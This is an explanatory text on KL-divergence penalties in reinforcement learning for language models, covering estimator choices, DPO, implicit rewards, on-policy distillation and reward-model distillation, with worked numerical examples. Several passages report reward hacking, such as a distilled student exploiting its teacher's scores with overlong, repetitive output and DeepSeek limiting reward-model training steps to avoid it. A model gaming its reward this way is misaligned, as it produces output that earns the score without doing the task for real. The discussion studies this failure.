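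Settings of ε vary widely. DeepSeek-R1's first stage of reinforcement learning used ε = 10, so a token could become 11 times as likely before clipping applied. The lower limit, 1 − ε, was −9, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping never limited reductions in a token's probability. According to the DeepSeek-R1 report, a low ε cuts off the gradient for many tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

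Other rules can have the same effect as clipping. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) shows that limiting an estimate of the KL divergence from π_old is equivalent to clipping w to a suitable range. DeepSeek-V3.2's training uses clipping and also discards whole responses with negative advantages if the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. Part of the difference between the two policies arises because the programs used for generation and training can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text.

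A KL penalty can also be measured from π_old, the policy that generated the batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this penalty for GRPO in its experiments, which train small models from scratch and so have no reference policy. Without the penalty (β = 0), GRPO's error rose during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. This is evidence for limiting step size, but not for a penalty towards π_ref.

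### Inside the reward or in the loss

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, as in the training step above, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The program treats a penalty in the reward as a fixed number attached to a sampled response, but differentiates a penalty in the loss directly.

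Either way, the program has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Three estimators are common, called k1, k2 and k3 after a note by John Schulman. The table gives their values at π* in the example, with δ denoting the log-ratio. The average weights each response by its target probability.

| Estimator | Formula | A | B | C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | δ | −0.768 | 0.232 | 1.232 | 0.297 |
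| k2 | δ²/2 | 0.295 | 0.027 | 0.760 | 0.353 |
| k3 | e^(−δ) − 1 + δ | 0.387 | 0.025 | 0.524 | 0.297 |

The true divergence is 0.297, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is too high. Single-sample estimates vary much more under k1, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 0.22 for k3. The k1 estimate is even negative for A, although a KL divergence never is. This makes k3 the better choice for measuring the divergence, and it looks like the better choice for training too.

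### Good estimates with wrong gradients

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that an estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average while its gradient is wrong. The policy determines both the log-ratio of each response and how often that response appears. Differentiating the estimate on a batch of samples accounts only for the change in the log-ratios, because the samples are already fixed.

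With k1 in the loss, what remains is the average of ∇ log π, which is zero. The program reports a sensible KL divergence and applies no penalty at all, only noise. With k2 in the loss, the gradient is that of the reverse KL, even though k2's value is biased. With k3, the gradient is that of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), and training approaches a different policy:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

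where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-response example this is (0.272, 0.248, 0.480). B ends below its reference probability of 0.3 instead of above it, and C gets 0.480 instead of 0.343. Judged by the original objective, this policy reaches a J of 0.718, whereas π* reaches 0.768. Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in simulations with 100 possible responses, where k3 in the loss led to the policy in this formula and not to π*. They regard the practice as a bug. The formula for k3 appears in DeepSeek-R1's training objective, and they found similar code in widely used open-source projects.

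When a response has many tokens, programs usually compute a penalty for each token and add them up, but the choice of one token affects the penalties on all later ones. An opening phrase might be equally likely under both policies but lead to text to which they assign different probabilities. Differentiating the token penalties separately misses this effect, even with k2. Putting k1 in the reward captures it, because each token's update then includes the log-ratios of all later tokens.

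*A Comedy of Estimators* tests these differences by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. The middle column gives the average gradient in the simplest case, a response of one token:

| Setting | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable, best accuracy |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
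| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable, lower accuracy |

When runs with k1 in the loss stayed stable, they did about as well as runs with no penalty, as the theory predicts. The collapse with k3 in the reward also makes sense, because the reverse and forward KL almost cancel near the reference, leaving hardly any penalty. Further away, subtracting the forward KL rewards the policy without limit for abandoning responses that the reference produces. The paper itself attributes the collapse to high bias and variance.

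The comparison between the two stable settings matters most in practice. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward improved Qwen's accuracy by 6% on mathematics tests and by 19% on college-level science questions, relative to k3 in the loss. For Llama the gains were 16% and 4%. Tang and Munos found a much smaller difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001. The correct gradient and the k3 gradient gave similar curves of training reward against KL divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for forward and reverse KL to be nearly the same.

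These results are compatible, since *A Comedy of Estimators* used penalties at least 50 times as strong. But its comparison holds β fixed, and the same β lets the policy move by different amounts under the two settings. Lower values of β gave better accuracy with both, so some of the gain may come from a difference in effective penalty strength rather than from a correct gradient. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing policies at equal divergence, though they reported training reward, not performance on new tasks. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the two policies started far apart, the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while using k3 in the loss made little progress.

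Using k3 in the loss can also make training unstable. Its gradient weights each sampled token by π_ref/π, which has no upper limit. A token that is 1,000 times less likely under the current policy than under the reference gets a weight of 1,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 reports that such tokens cause noisy updates, which accumulate and degrade the model's text. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that k3 was severely unstable in models that generate text by gradually refining a whole response, whereas k2 was stable. Its experiments apply the estimator to whole responses, whose log-ratios can be far larger than those of single tokens.

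DeepSeek-V3.2 repairs the gradient by multiplying k3 by π/π_old before differentiating it. Because the samples come from π_old, the product's average is the token-level KL divergence as a function of the current policy, and its gradient includes the missing part. The correction works token by token, so it still ignores the effect on later tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a hybrid that reports k3's value but uses k2's gradient. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces noise by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled one. Putting k1 in the reward is still the simplest option, and both theory and the available comparisons support it when the samples come from the current policy.

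### Who keeps the penalty

DeepSeek kept the penalty in both of its reports, but made it weak. DeepSeek-R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero used β = 0.001. If a correct answer earns 1 point, that point offsets the penalty on 1,000 nats of divergence, compared with the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their story continuations. The target policy is then almost exactly the reference policy restricted to correct answers, and it is a poor guide to where a training run of limited length will end. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so R1-Zero used about 26 references over its 10,400 training steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such stages have the same final target as a single stage with β/k, if each stage reaches its target.

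DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps the corrected k3 penalty but varies its strength by subject. The report says that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in some areas, such as mathematics. This is unsurprising, since a program can check mathematical answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* also found that weaker penalties gave better accuracy in mathematics. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) varied β in GRPO on Countdown, a number puzzle, and found that performance didn't consistently rise or fall with it.

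Others drop the penalty for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, says the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of the two available H100 processors. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, set β to 0, citing earlier work. Neither choice is evidence that training works better without a penalty, and these reports are too few to show how common each choice is. DeepSeek-V3.2's remark about mathematics is a claim about performance, but the report gives no figures to support it.

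### Training with β = 0

Without the penalty, π* no longer maximises the objective. In the three-response example, the policy that always answers C maximises it. With pass/fail rewards, many policies share the maximum and the gradient is zero at all of them, so which one the model approaches depends on where it started and the path it took.

Without a penalty, real runs usually stop before they converge, so the number and size of the updates determine the result. The first update is the same as with a penalty, because the log-ratios start at zero, but later updates differ. In the example, ten updates of the size used above raise C's probability from 0.1 to 0.78, while ten updates of half that size raise it to only 0.32. With a penalty of β = 1, both step sizes lead to 0.343 if training continues long enough.

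Stopping early keeps the policy near the reference, but it doesn't reproduce the effect of a penalty. After five unpenalised updates, the policy is (0.172, 0.525, 0.303), with an expected reward of 1.13 and a KL divergence of 0.415 from the reference. A penalised target with the same expected reward is (0.247, 0.375, 0.378), with a divergence of 0.367. The early-stopped policy has moved further for the same reward because ordinary gradient steps favour responses that are already common, so B gains quickly while C is still rare.

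The length of training can matter even when β is above zero. DeepSeek-R1's final stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the learned reward model for human preferences only in the last 400 because, according to its report, more steps with that model could lead to reward hacking. The penalty, at β = 0.001, evidently wasn't enough protection on its own.

Removing the penalty can also make training less stable. Large training systems often generate responses and update the model at the same time, so the responses come from a policy that is several updates old. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested this with delays of 5, 10 and 20 on Countdown. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with a β of only 0.005 stayed stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. The penalty helped even though a program checked the answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

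## Finding the reward that makes a chosen policy optimal

The formula for the target policy turns a reward into a policy, and it also works in reverse. Choose a policy π and set the reward to

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The factor exp(r/β) is then π/π_ref. Multiplying it by π_ref gives π, whose probabilities already add up to one, so Z equals 1 and π is the target policy for this reward. The reward is called the policy's implicit reward. Computing it takes only a text's probabilities under π and π_ref, which the two models can compute directly. Finding the target policy for a given reward is harder because it requires Z, which nobody can compute for real text.

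The two policies need the same support, meaning they give non-zero probability to the same responses, because finite scores can't add or remove possible responses. Language models normally meet this condition, since a softmax gives every token non-zero probability.

The reward is unique up to a constant for each prompt. If r and r′ have the same target, taking logarithms of the formula gives r/β − log Z = r′/β − log Z′ for every response, so r − r′ = β · (log Z − log Z′), which depends only on the prompt. A policy that has reached its target therefore preserves the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove under mild assumptions that every class of equivalent rewards contains the implicit reward of some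 policy.

In the example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table runs the mapping backwards at β = 1 for three policies:

| Chosen policy (A, B, C) | Implicit rewards | Shifted so that A scores 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | −0.768, 0.232, 1.232 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Equal thirds | −0.588, 0.105, 1.204 | 0, 0.693, 1.792 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.405, −1.204, −2.303 | 0, −1.609, −2.708 |

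The first policy is the target from the earlier sections, and its recovered rewards match the original scores exactly. The third nearly always gives the response that the reward model scored lowest, yet it too is optimal for some reward, so being optimal for a reward is no evidence that a policy is good. The policy doesn't determine β either, because with β = 0.5 and all these rewards half as large, the targets would be the same.

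### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on the inverse mapping, merges the two stages of RLHF into one. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a person prefers response y_w to response y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards. For the optimal policy π*, each reward equals β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the log Z terms cancel and the probability becomes

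σ(β · log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

This expresses the preference in terms of the policy alone. Putting a trainable policy π in place of π* and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

L(π) = −E[log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])]

The loss is the same as for an ordinary reward model, except that the implicit reward replaces the network's score. Training needs only a fixed set of labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling from the policy.

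Suppose labellers compare A, B and C according to the scores 0, 1 and 2, so they prefer C to A 88% of the time. With many such comparisons, the loss for this pair is lowest when σ(gap) is 0.88, which means C's implicit reward must exceed A's by 2. At β = 1, the policy then has the same odds of C against A as the target of penalised reinforcement learning.

The comparisons determine the reward gap of 2, and β determines how far the probabilities must move to produce it. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios of C and A must differ by 20, which multiplies C's odds against A by about 485 million. The reference policy and β enter DPO's loss through the implicit reward, and the loss contains no explicit KL penalty.

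The gradient shows what an update does. For each pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The σ factor is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when all log-ratios are zero. It falls to 0.12 once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 2, and it is 0.88 if the policy has the pair the wrong way round by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the text degenerate.

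DPO works best if π_ref is the model that generated the responses in the data. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred responses. In their experiments, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO and matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

The equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, given enough data and a network that can represent that optimum. Real datasets often contain each pair of responses only once. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the pair's implicit rewards grows, which allows degenerate solutions. These datasets also cover a tiny share of possible responses, so the implicit rewards of all other responses depend on how the network generalises.

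### Moving a reward to another base model

Since a reward and a reference determine a policy, the same reward can be combined with a new reference. This would be useful when a developer replaces a base model and doesn't want to repeat the fine-tuning. An earlier method by Mitchell and colleagues, emulated fine-tuning, takes the log-ratio of the old model after and before fine-tuning and applies it to the new one:

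π_new,tuned ∝ π_new · (π_old,tuned / π_old)

It has to run three models for every token. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, cut this to two by training the reward explicitly. Their reward network gives a score to every possible next token. During training, the program adds these scores to the old base model's log-probabilities and applies a softmax, which gives the target policy at β = 1. It then adjusts only the reward network so that this policy fits the training examples as well as possible. Z is practical to compute here because it is a sum over the vocabulary, not over whole responses. To use the reward with a new base model, the program adds the same scores to its log-probabilities.

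Chijiwa and colleagues point out that this doesn't reduce expressive power, because fine-tuned models and suitably normalised rewards correspond one to one. They give the normalisation as E_π_ref[r] = 1, which looks like a mistake for E_π_ref[exp(r)] = 1. An implicit reward at β = 1 always satisfies the corrected condition, but its average under the reference is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive and so can't equal 1.

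In the three-response example, combining the reward (0, 1, 2) with a new base model whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives the policy (0.053, 0.360, 0.587). If the new base model already behaves as the old one did after tuning, with probabilities of 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, adding the reward gives (0.072, 0.268, 0.660), the old model's target at β = 0.5. This counts the reward twice, so a transferred reward can overshoot on a base model that has already learned some of the behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples wouldn't overshoot this way, because it stops when the model fits the examples.

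Chijiwa and colleagues prove that a small change of base model has a limited effect. If the KL divergence between the two base models is at most ε, and exp(r) never exceeds its average by more than a fixed factor, the divergence between the tuned models is at most of order √ε. The method is also approximate because it works token by token. With a new base model, it picks each token without counting the rewards that later tokens could add, so the result is generally not the exact target for whole responses.

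The experiments covered image classifiers and language models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. For language, the reward learned from a large set of instructions and answers, and the tests were GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Some transfers went to a larger model trained on the same data, others to a model with better training data. Portable Reward Tuning was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning in both cases, and cheaper:

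| Time per token | Llama 2, 7B to 13B | Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New base model alone | 26.0 ms | 17.1 ms |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 39.8 ms | 24.4 ms |
| Portable Reward Tuning | 27.8 ms | 22.7 ms |

Part of the computation moves to training. In two tests with image models, each batch took longer than in ordinary fine-tuning, by 21% in one test and 30% in the other, while memory use rose by only 2%.

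The method requires both base models to have the same vocabulary, and it can't transfer a skill the reward hasn't learned. On HumanEval, a programming test, the reward trained with a one-billion-parameter Falcon3 model made the 7B and 10B versions worse than they were with no tuning. Chijiwa and colleagues think this happened because the small model had hardly improved at code during training, so its reward was noise for the larger ones.

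### A teacher's log-ratio as the reward

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, usually by training on text the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the responses, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the teacher's.

This is also penalised reinforcement learning with a particular reward. Let π_T be the teacher, set r = log(π_T/π_ref) and β = 1, and the objective becomes

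J(π) = E[log(π_T/π_ref)] − E[log(π/π_ref)] = −KL(π‖π_T)

The reference cancels, so maximising J moves the policy towards the teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this equivalence, using the rearrangement from a 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as log π_T with an entropy bonus, which amounts to choosing a uniform reference, though at β = 1 any reference gives the same objective.

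A teacher supplies a signal for every token, log π_T − log π, instead of one score for the finished response. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that training on this signal is a form of REINFORCE. Yang and colleagues note that current implementations credit each token only with its own signal and ignore its effect on later tokens. This simplifies training but only approximates the gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses.

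Once distillation has the form of a reward and a penalty, their relative weight becomes adjustable. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor λ, equivalent to setting β = 1/λ, and the target becomes

π* ∝ π_T^λ · π_ref^(1−λ)

When λ is between 0 and 1, this policy lies between the reference and the teacher. When λ is above 1, it moves past the teacher, further from the reference in the same direction. If the teacher is the β = 1 target in the three-response example, λ = 2 gives probabilities of (0.072, 0.268, 0.660), making C, the best response, nearly twice as likely as under the teacher.

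In one experiment, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of a four-billion-parameter student separately in different subjects, then distilled these specialist teachers back into the original model. With λ above 1, the student beat each teacher in that teacher's own domain, averaged over four mathematics and three coding benchmarks. None of the other methods they compared did so consistently.

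The formula helps explain how a student can outperform its teachers. If a specialist had reached its target under penalty strength β, its log-ratio would be r/β minus a constant. Multiplying that log-ratio by λ would give the target for the same reward under a penalty of β/λ. Extrapolating is therefore like continuing the specialist's training with a weaker penalty, and it should help as long as a weaker penalty would.

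The interpretation is less clear when the teacher is a larger model that was not trained from the student. The log-ratio then mixes what the teacher learned in post-training with every other difference between the two models. Yang and colleagues got better results in this case by using the version of the teacher from before its reinforcement learning as the reference. This requires access to that version and the compute to run it.

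Other methods use different models to define the reward and to anchor the penalty. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the log-ratio of a stronger and a weaker model as the reward and keeps the student's own base model as the reference. The target has the same form as in emulated fine-tuning, but here the student learns from it. *D²-OPD* (2026) describes a similar method, Direct-OPD, in which the reward is the change that post-training made to the teacher. Both rewards depend only on the relative preference between two models, so neither model has to be better than the student overall.

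A student's own samples limit what it can learn this way. Cui and colleagues distilled two teachers into a 1.5-billion-parameter student and tested it on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With one teacher, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. Whenever it solved one that the original student had missed in 256 attempts, they gave the original up to 1,024 attempts and checked the solutions by hand, and no such case remained. Only the original student got extra attempts, so the check doesn't show that it could solve more problems than the trained one. The result suggests that distillation mostly raised the frequency of solutions the student could already produce.

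### Is a policy a good reward model?

Every policy defines an implicit reward, but that reward may rank unfamiliar responses badly. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones trained from the same language models, on the same preferences and with the same loss. The explicit model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the response, which is a list of numbers computed from the text. The implicit model's score is β times the log-ratio, as in DPO.

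They trained both kinds from six models of one to eight billion parameters and measured how often each ranked the better response higher. Some tests used new examples from the training dataset. Others used a token-level shift (similar content in different words) or a domain shift (a different subject). For models trained on general chat, the token-level tests used responses paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the domain tests used mathematics and code. For models trained on mathematics, the token-level tests used a second mathematics dataset, and the domain tests used chat and code.

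| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models failed most clearly on the second mathematics dataset, where they scored 51.5%, hardly better than guessing. But the paper's title is broader than the results in the table support. The implicit models did about ten points better on new domains after training on chat, and neither kind of model learned anything from mathematics that carried over to chat and code.

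A smaller experiment isolates the effect of wording. Each prompt gave the model a statement to agree or disagree with, and the training data labelled four ways of agreeing as better than four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, almost always ranking unfamiliar disagreement above unfamiliar agreement.

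Razin and colleagues explain this by analysing how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of another response. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that the hidden representations stay fixed. With an explicit reward model, the step then raises the other response's score if its representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Representations largely capture meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response rises too, even if the two share no words.

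An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. For example, suppose the responses are single words, "Yes" is preferred to "No" in the training data, and "Sure" and "Never" do not appear. An update raises the logit for "Yes" and lowers the one for "No", but leaves the other two unchanged. The log-ratios of "Sure" and "Never" therefore change by the same amount, so their rewards remain tied however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that accuracy on unseen one-token responses stays at exactly 50%.

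Longer responses can do worse than that because the possible next tokens share a fixed total probability. If a paraphrase of the preferred response reaches a similar point in the sentence but continues with a different word, making the original word more likely makes the paraphrase's word less likely. Likewise, making a word in the rejected response less likely makes the words in its paraphrases more likely. This fits the 2% result well. It doesn't explain why implicit models did better when they were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

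They also test the rival explanation that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses in order to recognise them, and that writing is often harder than recognising. The inverse mapping shows why the model doesn't need to learn to write them. To score every correct response at least δ above every wrong one, the policy needs to raise the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 2 and β = 1, that factor is 7.4, so a model that is right once in a million attempts can learn to score every correct response above every wrong one while still being wrong more than 999,990 times in a million.

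One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models identified the correct route in 99.3% of new test pairs, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but generated no correct routes themselves. In the chat and mathematics tests, removing the reference from the implicit reward did not eliminate the gap between implicit and explicit models.

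Explicit reward models also put larger gaps between responses than implicit ones do, relative to the overall spread of their scores (1.01 against 0.81 on the chat data). Policy gradients are small when rewards vary little, so the larger gaps should make explicit scores easier to learn from.

Two later papers are relevant, though neither repeats the comparison. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, an eight-billion-parameter DPO model used as an implicit reward model averaged 55.4%, while similar-sized explicit models such as InternLM2-7B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 61.9% and 70.0%. These models differ in more than the type of reward, so the result only weakly supports Razin and colleagues. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a separate problem with using implicit rewards to judge the steps of a solution. Training uses a label to fit the log-ratio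 of the complete response, which does not ensure that the log-ratio of an unfinished response is a sensible score.

Scoring is similarly difficult for teachers in on-policy distillation, because they have to score text that they would rarely generate. Cui and colleagues reproduced a known failure in which a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught a smaller base model. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its responses ran to the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses reached its limit, and none were severely repetitive. Even before training, the teacher gave its highest scores to the student's overlong and repetitive responses.

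Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is an odd case. The reverse KL divergence is lowest when the student matches the teacher, which doesn't behave like this, so the objective had a suitable optimum and the student ended up far from it. A likely reason is that once a text has started to repeat itself, more repetition is the most probable continuation, so every repeated token scores well. Updates that credit each token only with its own score then never penalise the student for having started to repeat. Excluding responses that hit the length limit from training reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points, with the same teacher.

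## Training the policy to match the reward model's scores

DPO learns only which response in each pair people preferred, not how much better it was. Reward-model distillation also uses the size of the difference. It trains the policy to make the gap between two responses' implicit rewards match the gap between their scores from an explicit reward model. Like DPO, it can work from a fixed set of responses, so it avoids the repeated sampling that reinforcement learning needs.

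### Why DPO's loss has no stopping point

For one pair, DPO's loss is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. If a pair is judged several times and the judgments sometimes disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite gap. Many datasets have only one judgment per pair, so the observed preference rate is 100% and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

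In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) work out which policies this allows. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair, so none is both preferred and rejected, and that the model can adjust each response's probability independently. The loss then approaches its lower limit of zero whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and each preferred response keeps some probability, however small, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the pairs.

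In the three-response example at β = 1, suppose the only data are one judgment that C is better than A. A policy that gives A a probability of one in a billion, C a probability of 0.001 and B the rest has a gap of 15.6 and a loss of 0.0000002, whereas π* has a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.127. DPO's loss is therefore lower for a policy that makes the preferred response a hundred times less likely than the reference does.

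For any β above zero, the loss is lowest in the limit of an infinite gap, so changing β doesn't remove the problem. It does affect how far the log-ratios must move to produce a given gap, and so how quickly training approaches a degenerate policy.

Fisch and colleagues use a very simple language model to show how training can make a preferred response less likely. The model generates each word independently and ignores word order. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first, and people prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". Each DPO update lowers the loss by raising the logit of "cat" and reducing that of "dog" by the same amount. When each of these logits has moved by 1, the probability of "the cat sat" has risen from 0.016 to 0.021. When each has moved by 3, it has dropped to 0.002, and "cat cat cat" has a probability of 0.75.

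For this kind of model, an upper bound on the preferred response's probability provably falls with every training step if the two responses differ in the counts of more than one word. Probability moves to texts that repeat whichever word best separates the two responses. The decline is faster when the responses are similar, so stopping training early enough to protect similar pairs leaves the model undertrained on the others.

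Real language models take account of word order, and each of their parameters affects many responses, so these proofs show which outcomes the loss permits but can't predict which ones training will produce. Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they seem, because models have billions of parameters and datasets have only one or a few judgments per pair. They also cite earlier reports that DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses during training.

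### The distillation loss

Reward-model distillation replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

L(π) = E[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · (log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]))²]

The average is over prompts and pairs of responses, which don't need preference labels. As in DPO, taking differences cancels the log Z terms, so the loss is zero at π* and can be computed without Z. Each pair requires two scores and four log-probabilities.

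The squared error grows whether the implicit gap is too small or too large, which gives training a place to stop. In the example, C scores 2 more than A. The table compares the two losses when C and A are the only pair in the data:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Implicit gap, C minus A | DPO loss | Distillation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0.693 | 4 |
| π* (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | 2 | 0.127 | 0 |
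| 10⁻⁹, 0.999, 0.001 | 15.6 | 0.0000002 | 185 |
| 0.010, 0.978, 0.012 | 2 | 0.127 | 0 |

This argument holds only if the score gaps are finite. A reward model trained on single judgments has the same weakness as DPO, because its Bradley-Terry loss also keeps falling as the gaps grow. But developers can regularise the reward model or stop its training early, and once they freeze it, every gap is a fixed, finite number. Fisch and colleagues trained their reward models for 3,000 steps and their policies for 10,000. Distillation thus moves much of the regularisation into the reward model, so the policy will be poorly regularised if the scores it copies are.

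Another practical advantage is that the reward model can score all the responses once, in parallel, before policy training begins. It can also be much larger than the policy, and it need not be trained with a Bradley-Terry loss.

### What the data must cover

The last policy in the table has a distillation loss of zero but almost always answers B. Fitting the gap between C and A fixes the ratio of their probabilities but not their total, so B can take any share. A finite gap keeps the rejected response from vanishing relative to the preferred one, but it doesn't by itself keep both from losing nearly all their probability to a response outside the data. That second failure was half of the complaint against DPO.

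If we add a second pair, B and A, the two gaps determine the relative probabilities of all three responses, and only π* has zero loss.

Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy minimising the distillation loss also maximises the penalised objective J, for any β above zero. The theorem requires finite scores, a reference policy that can produce every response, and data that give some probability to every pair of responses to every prompt. It also assumes that the model can represent any policy. It would be enough for the pairs to link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses, as with Bradley-Terry scores. Real datasets don't meet even this weaker condition, so distillation still relies on how the network generalises.

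### Training against several reward models

A policy that matches the reward model's scores perfectly is still only as good as those scores. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) classifies PPO-based methods as sensitive to a wrong reward model and DPO-based methods as sensitive to a wrong reference policy. Distillation uses both a reward model and a reference policy, so an error in either changes the policy it fits.

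To allow for doubt about the scores, Fisch and colleagues propose a pessimistic version that uses a set S of plausible reward models. It looks for the policy with the best result under whichever member of S is least favourable to it:

max over π of min over r in S of { E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) }

The first two terms give the policy's gain in average score over the reference. Using the gain cancels any constant difference between reward models' scores. A very small set of reward models may not contain a good one, while a very large set keeps the policy close to the reference, because almost any change lowers the score under at least one model in the set.

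Their theorem shows that the solution is whichever of the reward models' target policies has the smallest forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). A target's net improvement over the reference under its own reward model, after subtracting the penalty, is β times this divergence, so the closest target is the one with the least improvement. Suppose one reward model scores A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them as 0, 0.5 and 1. At β = 1 their targets have forward KLs of 0.268 and 0.062, so the pessimistic choice is the second target, (0.439, 0.362, 0.199).

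Fisch and colleagues state the theorem for any set of reward models, but it isn't generally true unless the set includes all weighted averages of its members. For example, if the set contains only two reward models and they give exactly opposite scores, any gain under one is a loss under the other. The policy with the best worst case is then the reference policy, which is the target of the two models' average but not of either model.

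For training, they turn the problem into a loss with two parts:

min over r in S of L(π; r) + γ · KL(π_ref‖π)

where L(π; r) is the distillation loss for reward model r and γ sets the weight of the forward KL. For each batch, the program uses the reward model whose gaps the current policy already fits best. That choice alone isn't pessimistic. The caution comes from the KL term, which favours reward models whose targets are near the reference.

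The KL term also helps when the data don't cover every response. If the data contain only the pair C and A, and γ is very small, the best policy is (0.314, 0.300, 0.386). C and A have the right ratio, and B keeps its reference probability instead of taking an arbitrary share. Fisch and colleagues show that, even with a single reward model, the term amounts to pessimism over all reward functions whose score gaps are close to that model's on average. Adding the same term to DPO's loss also gives DPO a finite optimum under simplifying assumptions.

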